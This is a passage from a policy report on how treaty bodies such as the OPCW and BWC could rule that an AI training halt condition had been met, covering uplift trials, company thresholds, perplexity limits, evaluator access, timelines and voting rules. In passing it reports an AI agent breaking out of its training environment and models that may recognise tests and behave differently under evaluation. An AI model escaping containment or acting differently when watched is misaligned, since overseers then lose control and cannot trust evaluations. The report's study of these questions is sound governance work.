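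| The probability of a doubling is at least 5% | Yes |
| The probability of a doubling is at least 10% | No |
| A study has shown at least a doubling on computer-based tasks | Yes |

If all 41 members of the Executive Council read the evidence honestly, they would vote unanimously against a halt under the first wording and unanimously for one under the second. The outcome would therefore depend on the wording negotiators had chosen years earlier, whatever majority the voting rule required.

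The wording also affects what evidence anyone collects. If a halt requires a demonstrated danger, a company can avoid one by running no trials, or by running trials too small to detect the danger. If a halt applies until someone rules out the danger, the company has a strong reason to pay for a large trial, but a harmless model may stay blocked for lack of data.

A conclusive trial would have to be much larger than the 2025 trial, which had 76 or 77 people in each group. By standard formulas, if 6.6% of people succeed without AI, researchers would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate. They would need about 460 to have the same chance of ruling out a doubling if AI makes no difference. A trial with easier tasks would need fewer volunteers, because more people would complete them, but success would be weaker evidence of the ability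 to make a weapon.

### How Anthropic applies its own thresholds

AI companies already make judgements of this kind. Anthropic has a written policy that sets thresholds for dangerous abilities. According to the *System card* for its model Claude Opus 4, Anthropic could not rule out in 2025 that the model would give significant help with biological weapons, so it released the model under stricter safeguards without waiting for proof of danger.

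The policy now has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. According to *CB Threat Models*, a summary of the policy, a model reaches the lower threshold, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. The higher threshold, CB-2, concerns new weapons.

In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treats the model as having reached CB-1, though a company can apply a threshold's safeguards without claiming to have proved that its model has crossed it. In November, the company judged that a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed CB-2. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability beforehand.

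When Anthropic assessed an earlier model, Mythos 5, it concluded that the model had not crossed the CB-2 threshold but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that without safeguards Mythos 5 could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

Both statements can be true because of how Anthropic now defines CB-2. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a database of companies' terms, records a change of wording in 2026. The older definition focused on help to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". To meet the newer one, a model must be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. A model could greatly help a well-funded team without being able to replace its best scientists. Under the older wording, Anthropic would have found it harder to conclude that Mythos 5 had not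 crossed the threshold.

Anthropic describes the change as a clarification. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts that replacing scarce experts is a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering only that one. He also expects the company to change a threshold if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless. Doing so may be sensible for a company managing its own risks, but a halt condition would not bind anyone if the interested party could reword it.

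Outsiders would also struggle to check the result. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an independent assessment of Mythos 5.2's predecessor, notes that Anthropic depended heavily on tests that need human experts. An international body could not rerun these tests with a computer alone, so it would have to find its own specialists or rely on the company's.

It would also have to decide which version of a model to test. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, these are two configurations of one model, and Fable, the general-use version, has extra safeguards in fields such as biology. Fable might therefore pass a test that Mythos failed. For a decision about training, the less protected version seems better to test, because anyone who stole the model could try to remove its safeguards.

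Anthropic's practice is an imperfect guide for governments because crossing CB-1 costs the company much less than a halt would. It adds safeguards and can still sell the model, which makes it easier to act on a danger it has only failed to rule out. Governments might accept the same low standard of proof for requiring safeguards, but would probably demand much stronger evidence before stopping an industry.

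Anthropic has also moved away from yes-or-no answers. *Section 2*, a summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the policy Anthropic adopted in February 2026 puts less weight on whether a model is above or below a threshold and more on an overall assessment of risk. Such an assessment may describe an uncertain danger better, but a body deciding whether training must stop has to answer yes or no.

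### Would a single number settle it?

Laboratory trials are slow and open to dispute, so a measure that a computer can calculate is attractive. OpenAI proposed one in November 2026. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by the company's chief scientist, argues for comparing models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, and reports OpenAI's own figures.

A language model reads text as tokens, each a word or part of a word, and gives a probability to every possible next token. If it gave probability p to the token that came next, its loss on that token is −ln p. The model's loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of this over a long text. Perplexity is e raised to that average, and lower values of either mean better predictions. A loss of 0.69 corresponds to a perplexity of 2, meaning the model is on average as uncertain as someone guessing a coin toss.

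Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when models reach a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, though he does not know what they will be. He proposed that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until people can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took up the idea in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They suggested that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve, but that a company should have to show that it has adequate safeguards before passing each one.

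OpenAI's proposal resembles a series of halt conditions with no one to enforce them. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI did say that it temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models in September, when an AI agent broke out of its closed training environment. A company can therefore stop on its own judgement, but OpenAI complained of "a real competitive cost" and wants shared rules so that cautious companies do not fall behind.

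On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with his own company's figures and an offer to work together on shared measures. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. A report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), sets them out:

- Loss measures only pretraining, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. It misses improvements from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which the model practises tasks and gets feedback. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's overall measure of ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score, 137 against 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.
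- Developers could change their training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable. Evading the limit would cost them almost nothing.
- A limit on pretraining alone would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk that models will act against people's intentions.

A further problem is that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token (David Manheim, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, 2026). If a passage has a total loss of 70, a model that splits it into 100 tokens has a loss of 0.70 per token, and one that splits it into 125 has a loss of 0.56, although both predicted the passage equally well. Companies could solve this by measuring loss per character on the same text, but they would have to agree on which text to use.

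The remaining objections are harder to fix, but Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, still think a perplexity limit would do some good, though less than other ways of slowing development. They agree that developers could game the limit, but think it would be harder to game than a requirement to write a convincing safety case, because it sets a definite number. Kaplan would also keep measuring loss, along with models' overall ability after training, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research.

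Using several measures would make evasion harder but would bring back the problem of wording. Negotiators would have to decide whether a model had to cross one limit or all of them to trigger a halt. Both companies are also mainly concerned with keeping control of very capable AI. A BWC meeting or the Executive Council could not learn from a perplexity score whether a model could help somebody make a weapon. Larsen and colleagues note that Pachocki himself listed the measure's distance from practical safety tests among its weaknesses.

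### Who could demand access to a model?

Any OPCW member can request a challenge inspection of any location in another member state, but the request must concern possible non-compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention. Training a general-purpose model doesn't violate the Convention, so training alone wouldn't justify inspecting a company's data centre. Even if inspectors got in, the Verification Annex lets the host protect sensitive information, for example by covering equipment and logging off computer systems. These precautions are reasonable at most chemical plants, but an AI company's host state could use them to switch off the system that the inspectors had come to examine.

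The BWC gives nobody a comparable right. A government concerned about a foreign company's model could ask for consultations or complain to the Security Council, but it could not require a test.

Governments can do more to assess AI models through their own laws. The European Union's AI Act, for example, allows the European Commission to request access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it. But the act mainly concerns models that companies put on the European market, and a halt condition might depend on a model that a company keeps for its own use.

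Companies also grant access voluntarily. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announced a plan to host independent evaluators from several organisations. They would see internal systems and data comparable to what the company's own risk assessors see, and would report incidents. An international body would learn a great deal from these evaluators. But a company that offers access can withdraw it, most easily when the results threaten its business, so a treaty would have to make the access compulsory.

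Access alone would not guarantee a reliable test. The evaluators would need to know that the company had given them its most capable model, and that the model was behaving as it would outside the test. Pachocki expects models to become better at recognising evaluations. If they then behave differently, a good result may show only how the model acts during a test.

The United States has instead proposed using AI to check on states. In a speech to the UN General Assembly in September 2025, President Donald Trump promised an international effort to enforce the BWC with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust", but he did not explain how it would work. BWC members had not adopted such a system by the time the Working Group's last session opened in December 2026, and the group's unfinished draft left verification to a new body that would discuss possible measures. AI might help that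 body spot inconsistencies in the yearly forms, trade records or scientific papers, but this would not give anyone the right to examine a company's model.

### The scientific advisers

Most diplomats could not evaluate a trial or a loss curve. The OPCW has a Scientific Advisory Board for this kind of problem, as Article VIII provides. Its 25 independent experts advise the Director-General, who can pass their advice to the Council and the Conference. After the Salisbury poisoning, for example, the board advised the Director-General, on request, about new types of nerve agent. The member states then decided which chemicals to add to the Schedules.

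The OPCW held a conference on AI in Morocco in October 2024, and in 2025 a temporary working group of the board began examining the risks AI poses to the Convention and how AI could help carry it out. The group could review published studies of uplift and explain how far they apply to chemistry, since the 2025 laboratory trial tested only biology. The group has no power to obtain an unreleased model, and the Council does not have to follow its advice.

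BWC members are still negotiating their equivalent. Under the Working Group's draft, a review group would discuss scientific developments, and a smaller reporting committee would prepare annual reports for the states parties. The experts would serve as individuals. Lopez Conte (2026) reports in *UNIDIR advances dialogue on science and technology for the Biological Weapons Convention* that UNIDIR has held discussions on how such advice could work and on more practical tools.

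The dispute over consensus is unresolved. If the whole committee had to agree on every conclusion, one member could keep a warning about AI out of the report. If the committee could record majority and minority views, it would give governments a more useful account of uncertain evidence, though a government that disliked the majority's conclusion could quote the minority.

Either advisory body would need people who understand both AI models and biology or chemistry. Many of these people work for the companies whose models they would judge, or receive research money from them. For example, one funder of Hong and colleagues' trial was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The researchers state that funders were consulted on parts of the design but had no authority over it, and they registered their main outcome before the work began. A treaty body could require the same safeguards and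 make companies pay into a common fund, so that no developer chose who tested its model.

Good advisers could narrow the disagreement about what a trial had found, but they could not say how much uplift justified a halt, because that is a choice about risk. If the treaty left that choice open, governments would make it when they voted, with their own companies' interests in mind. The votes on Syria suggest that a careful technical report might then change few minds. Negotiators could reduce this problem by setting the test, the threshold and the standard of proof in advance, so that advisers would only have to report whether a model had met them.

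## How long would a finding take?

Either body could decide within weeks if the main powers agreed. If the state concerned disputed the facts and nobody yet had the authority to check them, a finding could take years, and most of that time would pass before anyone voted.

### Where the time went in four cases

The table divides each of four cases into three stages. Investigation runs from the event until a body receives a formal request or an investigators' report. Deliberation runs from then until that body makes a decision or closes its meeting, and the decision stage runs from then until the final outcome.

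| Case | Investigation | Deliberation | Decision | Total | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuba's crop pest, 1996–97 | 252 days | 58 days | 110 days | 420 days | No conclusion |
| Russia's claims about Ukraine, 2022 | 110 days | 72 days | 54 days | 236 days | No agreed verdict, and no inquiry |
| Syria's stockpile, 2013 | None needed | 37 days | Same day | 37 days | Plan for destroying it |
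| Ltamenah attacks, 2017–21 | 1,111 days | 92 days | 286 days | 1,489 days | Syria held responsible, then suspended |

Russia's complaint did not concern a single event, so the count starts on 11 March 2022, when the Security Council first discussed the claims, according to Lentzos.

In the Ltamenah case, three years passed before the investigators reported. The Executive Council voted only three months later. If it had voted on the day of the report, the whole case would have taken 46 months instead of 49.

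The investigation itself took ten months, less than a third of those three years. About 15 months passed before the Conference authorised the OPCW to name the attackers, and almost another year before the new team started work. The earlier UN–OPCW investigators could have taken on the case until Russia vetoed the renewal of their mandate in November 2017. For the next 19 months, nobody at the OPCW had both the authority and the staff to work out who was responsible.

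The lack of an authorised investigator therefore caused a much longer delay than the Council's voting rule did. But a veto helped cause that lack by removing the first investigators, and a two-thirds vote created the second team. A voting rule may matter more when states set up an investigator than when they judge its findings.

Much of the last stage was spent waiting for meetings. Syria had 90 days to comply, and the Director-General reported after 97 days that it had not. OPCW's *Report by the Director-General* (2020) went to a Council session five months later, in March 2021. The Trench explains that the Conference dealt with its budget first and left Syria until April. The compulsory 24-hour pause before a Conference vote hardly affected the total.

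The BWC's procedure was quicker once a state had asked for a meeting. The formal meeting opened 56 days after Cuba's request and 58 days after Russia's, both within the 60-day limit. Cuba had its final answer 168 days after its request, and Russia lost its Security Council vote after 126 days. Neither case included an independent investigation, so their "investigation" column covers only the time the governments spent exchanging accusations and replies. The United States took more than five weeks to answer Cuba's first complaint, according to the dates in *Treaties are like roses* (Zanders, 2022). The chairman of the meeting on Cuba's complaint reported that he could reach no conclusion, and added that the case showed the importance of having an effective protocol as soon as possible.

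The 2013 decision on Syria took only 37 days because Russia and the United States had already agreed on the plan. Consensus can be quick when the states that matter agree, but in this case the Council did not have to decide a disputed fact, such as who had carried out the attack on Ghouta.

By coincidence, the Council also took 37 days in 2016 to get from the first draft of its decision on Syria to a vote, in which four states opposed the decision. It already had investigators' findings. Five weeks therefore seems a reasonable estimate of how fast the Council can act on a disputed case when the evidence is ready.

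### How quickly new models arrive

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025, and Opus 4.6 was in use by February 2026. The software developer Willison (2026) reports in *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months* that Anthropic announced Mythos in April without a general release, then released Fable 5 in June. Fable 5.1 followed in September, and Willison was using Fable 5.2 by 9 November. Anthropic therefore produced five new flagships in the 350 days after Opus 4.5, an average of one every 70 days, not counting cheaper models such as Opus 5.5.

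The gaps between releases are shorter across the industry. Willison puts Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in one class of ability, and thinks Google's Gemini 4 Neon may belong there too. If it does, another model of that class arrived about every five weeks after Fable 5. Releases also cluster. The CODEW's *AI Watch* (2026) counts releases from four companies within 72 hours in September.

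Releases are only a rough guide to training, because a company finishes training a model before selling it and may keep some models for its own use. By the time an evaluator reports on one model, the company may already be training the next.

The independent evaluator METR estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. At that rate, a year spent waiting for a finding allows about as much progress on those tasks as two years did before.

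The estimate is uncertain and relies on Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many tests. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that this index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the conclusion.

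Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace of AI progress has not changed, apart from a jump with Mythos. The acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are included. An international body without access to those models could therefore overestimate how much time it had.

If AI has doubled the pace, it must have sped up the researchers by more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much more. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. The argument has three steps:

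1. Models improve through more computing power and through better methods. If each supplied half of past progress, and computing power keeps growing as before, better methods must arrive three times as fast for the total to double. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.
2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only the work speeds up, the results grow with the square root of the work. Getting results two to three times as fast then takes four to nine times as much work.
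3. Faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so the necessary gain keeps rising. Cotra puts it at about ten times by now. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve times.

These figures depend on a very simple model, but they help explain why the pace might increase again. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Treaty deadlines would not change as development sped up. BWC members set their 60-day limit in 1991, and a developer can now do far more in 60 days than it could two years ago.

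Faster progress on well-specified tasks does not necessarily mean that uplift is growing at the same rate, because a model can improve greatly at programming without making anyone better at growing cells.

METR's work also indicates how long a technical investigation takes when the company cooperates. According to Bot Mutiny, it occupied the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff from 12 August to 29 October and involved about fifteen interviews. METR published its report a week later, twelve weeks after the work began, which is longer than the average gap between Anthropic's flagship releases. Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 both came out before METR finished.

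Reviewing documents is faster. On 12 March, METR (2026) published its review of a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. The version it examined was dated 29 days earlier. But such a review depends on what the company has chosen to test and write down. In May, METR (2026) judged that another Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI research, partly because the report relied on a weak staff survey.

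A finding about a model that its developer has already replaced can still be useful. Under the sample clause at the start of this report, a finding would forbid training any more capable model, so it would also stop work on the successors, though it could not undo training already completed.

### One disputed case through both bodies

Suppose that on Monday 1 March 2027, day 0, an evaluator reports that a company's newest model meets the halt condition. The host state disputes this, and on 8 March, day 7, other states request a finding. The timetables below rest on these assumptions:

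- An agreement already in force gives the body authority to make the finding and obliges states to act on it. Negotiating that agreement could take years, which the count leaves out.
- Otherwise, both bodies keep their present procedures.
- A new technical assessment takes four weeks to arrange and, like METR's, twelve weeks to carry out and publish.
- The company releases a new flagship every 70 days after day 0, and a comparable model appears somewhere in the world every 35 days.
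- Models improve at twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025.

On the BWC's fast path, members accept the evaluator's report as sufficient evidence. The formal meeting opens on 3 May, 56 days after the request, the same interval as in the Cuban case. The host state has doubts but does not object, so the meeting adopts the finding by consensus on Friday 7 May.

On the middle path, the meeting instead asks for a second assessment, which begins on 4 June and ends on 27 August. The host state accepts the result, and a second meeting adopts the finding by consensus on 22 October. On the slow path, the host state objects throughout. The chairman reports on 23 August that no conclusion is possible, 168 days after the request, as in the Cuban case.

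On the OPCW's fast path, the Executive Council also accepts the evaluator's report. It votes on 14 April, 37 days after the request, which is how long the Council took to get from first draft to vote in 2016. The finding gets at least 28 votes.

On the middle path, the Council uses that vote to order a new assessment. The results arrive on 4 August, and the Council adopts the finding 92 days later, the time it took after the Ltamenah report. On the slow path, the agreement named no investigator and the host state refuses access. The members first have to create a team, and the process from then until the Council's vote takes as long as it did for Ltamenah.

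| Body and path | Date of finding | Day | New flagships from the company | Comparable models worldwide | Equivalent progress at the earlier pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPCW, fast | 14 April 2027 | 44 | 0 | 1 | 3 months |
| BWC, fast | 7 May 2027 | 67 | 0 | 1 | 4 months |
| BWC, middling | 22 October 2027 | 235 | 3 | 6 | 15 months |
| OPCW, middling | 4 November 2027 | 248 | 3 | 7 | 16 months |
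| OPCW, slow | June 2030 | 1,203 | 17 | 34 | 6.6 years |
| BWC, slow | Never | – | No limit | No limit | No limit |

Both fast paths end before the company's next flagship model is due, but the BWC path ends only three days before. They are fast because nobody repeats the evaluator's work. A host state with a large AI industry would almost certainly demand a second test, so the middling paths seem more realistic for a disputed case.

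The BWC is slightly quicker on the middling path only because the host state gives way. If it did not, the BWC would produce no finding, while the Council could still adopt one with 28 votes. BWC members could also avoid the slow path by voting under Rule 28. They would have to call for the vote by Wednesday 5 May for the 48-hour wait to end before the meeting closed.

The Council's middling path could be shorter. If investigators had standing authority and could start on the day of the request, the finding would come 65 days earlier. A Council vote 37 days after the report, instead of 92, would save another 55. With both changes, the finding would arrive on 7 July, day 128, after one new flagship and three comparable models. Once an investigator is in place, the time governments take to deliberate therefore matters almost as much as the time it takes to start an investigation.

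If the proposal fell even one vote short of the required 28 on 4 November, the Council could not normally reconsider it until March 2028, by which time the company would have released five new flagships.

Nobody knows whether companies will keep up the present pace of releases until 2030, so the number of releases on the slow path is not a forecast. The progress figures are uncertain even for 2027. The OPCW's middling path would allow about eleven months of progress at the earlier pace if Anthropic's models were improving 1.3 times as fast as before, and about two years if they were improving three times as fast.

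States could gain time by writing a halt condition that applies before a dangerous model exists. Cotra explains that Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research applies if the company observes or expects progress at twice the earlier rate. On 10 November 2026, five days after METR's report, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models. Similar wording in a treaty could let states request a finding while a model was still in training. But a host state could dispute a forecast even more easily than a test result.

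A government that accepted the evaluator's report would not have to wait for either body. In June 2026 the US government placed Fable 5 under export controls three days after its release, which effectively banned the model until 1 July, according to Willison. That order stopped people from using a finished model and did not halt training, but it shows how quickly a willing host state can act.

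## Would a different decision rule do better?

The Chemical Weapons Convention already has one rule that makes it much harder for an objecting state to block action. If one member demands an inspection of another, the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council vote to stop it. Other international bodies let a simple majority or a single official decide. Under rules like these, a finding could be made against the wishes of the host state, the country whose companies train the AI model. But such rules would also make it easier to act on a false alarm, and they might lead the host state to stay out of the agreement or leave it.

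### How a challenge inspection works

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, any member can request a challenge inspection of any place in another member state where it suspects a violation:

1. The requesting state sends its request to the Executive Council and the Director-General at the same time, with the information behind its suspicion.
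2. The Director-General checks that the request is complete and starts preparing. The host state must hear of it at least 12 hours before the inspectors reach the country.
3. The Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection, and may do so only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the scope of the treaty. Stopping it takes 31 of the 41 members, and neither of the two states concerned may take part in the decision.
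4. The inspectors and the host negotiate the boundary of the site. Under the treaty's Verification Annex, the host must give access within 108 hours of the team's arrival, and the inspection can last 84 hours. The host may protect secrets that have nothing to do with the treaty.
5. The inspectors report what they found and how far the host cooperated. Their final report is due within 30 days.
6. The Council considers whether a violation occurred and whether the request was an abuse. If it was, the Council can look at making the requesting state pay.

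Stopping an inspection takes the votes of 31 of the Council's 41 members, so eleven members can protect it by voting against stopping it or by abstaining. If both states concerned sit on the Council, only 39 members can vote, and nine are enough to protect the inspection. The inspection report should be ready about six weeks after the request, even if everyone uses all the time allowed.

The reverse vote applies only to the inspection, where it prevents a majority friendly to the host from keeping inspectors out. The Council would still need its usual 28 votes to find afterwards that the host broke the treaty, so 14 members could block that finding.

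### Why no state has asked for one

No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever requested a challenge inspection. By the time the treaty was just over five years old, the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violations, but the Center for Nonproliferation Studies noted that no member had yet requested an inspection.

In April 2018, after a chlorine attack on the Syrian town of Douma killed about 43 people, the United States, Britain and France bombed three sites that they linked to Syria's chemical weapons. One was the Barzah research centre, which OPCW inspectors had visited the previous November without seeing anything that broke the treaty. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) argues that the three governments should have requested an inspection instead of bombing.

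Those visits may not have proved much. The OPCW told Syria on 19 January 2017 to expect the first inspection of Barzah on 29 January. Syria postponed it, citing security, and let the team in on 25 February. The inspectors did not see every area, even though the Council had ordered access to every room. Greengarden points out that five weeks was long enough to move any chlorine cylinders. A challenge inspection would have given Syria only days of notice.

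Governments have several reasons not to request a challenge inspection. A state that requests one has to reveal some of what it knows, and it looks foolish if the inspectors find nothing. The accused state can respond with a request of its own. Governments have also had less hostile ways to get information, such as consultations and the special missions to Syria. And the longer the procedure goes unused, the more aggressive the first request will seem. The Arms Control Association (2021) urged members to "establish a precedent for challenge inspections", but they have not done so. The rule takes away the Council's power to delay, but some government still has to be willing to request an inspection.

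### What a reverse vote would have let through

Past votes in the Executive Council suggest what would happen if the reverse vote covered more than inspections. In the table, a proposal goes ahead unless 31 members vote against it.

| Proposal | Yes–no–abstain | Actual result | Under a reverse vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give Syria 90 days to declare its weapons, 2020 | 29–3–9 | Passed | Goes ahead |
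| No confidence in the Director-General, 2002 | 17–5–18 | Failed | Goes ahead |
| Joint Russian–British inquiry into the Salisbury poisoning, 2018 | 6–15–17 | Failed | Goes ahead |

All three proposals would have gone ahead under this rule, including a Russian one that only six members supported. Governments would vote differently if abstaining let a proposal through, but the results might not change much. If every state that abstained in 2002 had voted no, there would have been 23 votes against, eight short of the 31 needed to block the proposal. In the Salisbury case there would have been 32, one more than needed.

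A reverse vote suits steps that do little harm when the suspicion is wrong. An inspection causes an innocent state some inconvenience but can clear it. If AI training were halted, an innocent company would lose money and time from the first day.

### Four rules in use elsewhere

| Body or agreement | Who decides | If there is no agreement | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN sanctions on Iran, under Resolution 2231 | One party to the nuclear deal starts the process; the Security Council can stop it | Sanctions return after 30 days | Binding on all UN members |
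| International Atomic Energy Agency's Board | Simple majority of those voting | No finding | Finding of non-compliance, which can go to the Security Council |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | Two-thirds of those voting, with majorities of both developing and developed countries | Existing limits stay | New limits bind every party |
| World Health Organization (WHO) | The Director-General, after hearing experts | The Director-General still decides | Recommendations only |

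The Iran procedure comes closest to an automatic halt. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and the Security Council lifted its sanctions through Resolution 2231. Any state in the deal could notify the Council of what it believed to be a serious breach. The sanctions would then return unless the Council adopted a resolution within 30 days to keep them lifted. A permanent member could veto that resolution, which would bring the sanctions back, but it could not use its veto to protect Iran from them.

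France, Germany and the United Kingdom gave notice on 28 August 2025. On 19 September, a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted got four of the nine votes it needed. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal to allow six more months also got four. The sanctions returned on schedule on the night of 27 September, New York time.

The three European governments only had to say they believed Iran had broken the deal, without winning a vote on it. But Iran, Russia and China refused to accept that the sanctions were legally back, arguing that the Europeans had not been entitled to use the procedure. Five years earlier, the United States had tried to use it after leaving the deal, and most of the Council rejected its right to do so. Reversing the default moved much of the argument about Iran to the question of who was entitled to start the procedure.

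At the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a finding fails unless enough Board members vote for it, but the threshold is lower than the OPCW Executive Council's two-thirds of all members. On 12 June 2025 the 35-member Board found Iran in breach of its duty to cooperate with nuclear inspections, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions. Under the Council's rule, the resolution would have fallen five short of the 24 votes needed. The Board can refer such a finding to the Security Council and withdraw technical help, but it cannot impose sanctions itself. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and in early July Iran suspended cooperation with the agency. Inspectors had less access after the finding than before it, though the war probably explains more of that than the vote does.

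The Montreal Protocol shows that states will sometimes accept binding majority decisions about an important industry. Its members can speed up the phase-out of chemicals that the treaty already controls, and the new limits bind everyone after six months, with no right to opt out. Members must first try for consensus. If that fails, the decision needs a double majority, so neither rich nor poor countries can outvote the other group as a whole. Controlling a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

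They have agreed on all of these adjustments by consensus, so they have never needed to vote. The possibility of a vote may have helped, but it also helped that companies could usually sell a substitute for the chemical they were giving up. A company that has to stop training more capable models has no obvious substitute to sell.

The WHO's Director-General can declare an international health emergency even if the affected country disagrees. A committee of experts gives non-binding advice. In July 2022 nine members opposed declaring an emergency over mpox and six supported it, and the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared one anyway. By contrast, Ebo and Prizeman report that many UN expert groups on disarmament need agreement from every member to recommend anything, and that a single government's expert has sometimes blocked a report.

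One official, the WHO's Director-General, can declare a health emergency quickly, but the declaration leads only to recommendations, which lapse after three months unless renewed. When the WHO declared an emergency over COVID-19 in January 2020, it advised against travel restrictions, but many countries imposed them anyway. Governments would be much less likely to give one person this power if the declaration bound them.

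### What the AI treaty proposals say

Several researchers have drafted treaties to stop or limit dangerous AI training. They have generally paid more attention to what the limit should be than to who decides that somebody has reached it, and by what majority.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty covering models trained with more than a set amount of computation. AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test models, would examine each model during development. If they judge a model's risk unacceptable, "states parties should ensure its development is paused".

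The proposal gives no voting rule for the institutes. Suppose the British institute considers an American model too dangerous and the American institute does not. The American institute may have seen more of the model because, as Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge, institutes may get full access only to models developed in their own countries. They propose that institutes recognise one another's results, which works well only when the results agree. Enforcement would also fall to the host state, here the United States, which would have its own institute's approval to continue.

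The proposal also leaves the default unclear. It requires the institutes to be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which puts the burden on the developer. But the duty to pause applies when they determine that it does pose one. If the evidence is inconclusive, as it was in the laboratory trial with 153 novices, the institutes could be unconvinced that a model is safe and also unable to determine that it is dangerous. A treaty would have to specify whether the duty to pause applies in that case.

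Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) offer a full draft with much more detail about decisions in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that sees AI much smarter than humans as a threat to human survival. Their agreement would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, a computer's basic arithmetic steps. Some models released in 2025 had already used four or five times that many, so most frontier training would have to stop as soon as the agreement took effect.

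A limit on training computation largely avoids the need for a finding. Scher and colleagues would prefer a limit based on what a model can do, but they think nobody can reliably predict that before training it. Inspectors can measure computation beforehand, so the limit can apply before the danger it is meant to prevent exists.

The draft also creates an Executive Council, unrelated to the OPCW's. Its first members would be the United States and China, and it would act only by consensus: "If consensus cannot be reached, the proposed changes are not adopted." A technical body under a Director-General would run the system day to day, but either country could veto that body's decisions.

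What this would mean for a host state that objects depends on the host and on the stage of training:

- Before a run starts: a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. If China's inspectors refuse, an American company cannot begin, whatever the US government thinks.
- During a run: the technical body can order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities. If the company is American, the United States can veto the order.
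- In another country: a company in France or Japan would have to obey a pause unless the United States or China vetoed it. Its own government would have no vote.

Requiring two countries to agree makes it hard both to start a new training run and to stop one already under way. Negotiators could make runs easier to stop by requiring both countries to reapprove them at regular intervals, so that either could end a run by refusing.

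The Director-General can act before the Council does only if delay would be a security risk. He or she can then lower the computation limits immediately for 30 days. After that, the change lapses unless the Council approves it, and either country can veto that approval. On a plain reading, neither country can veto the change during the 30 days, but another clause gives each country a general veto over the technical body, so a real treaty would need to make clear whether that veto applies.

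The draft is weakest on suspected cheating by one of the two main powers. The Council decides by consensus whether to order a challenge inspection and whether a state has broken the agreement, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of itself or a finding against it. This rule is worse for inspections than the one in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which keeps the accused state out of the decision. If the Council is deadlocked, the draft lets any party take "Protective Actions" as a last resort, ranging from computer sabotage to military strikes, and asks other parties not to retaliate. A deadlock between two nuclear powers could therefore end in a choice between doing nothing and attacking a data centre.

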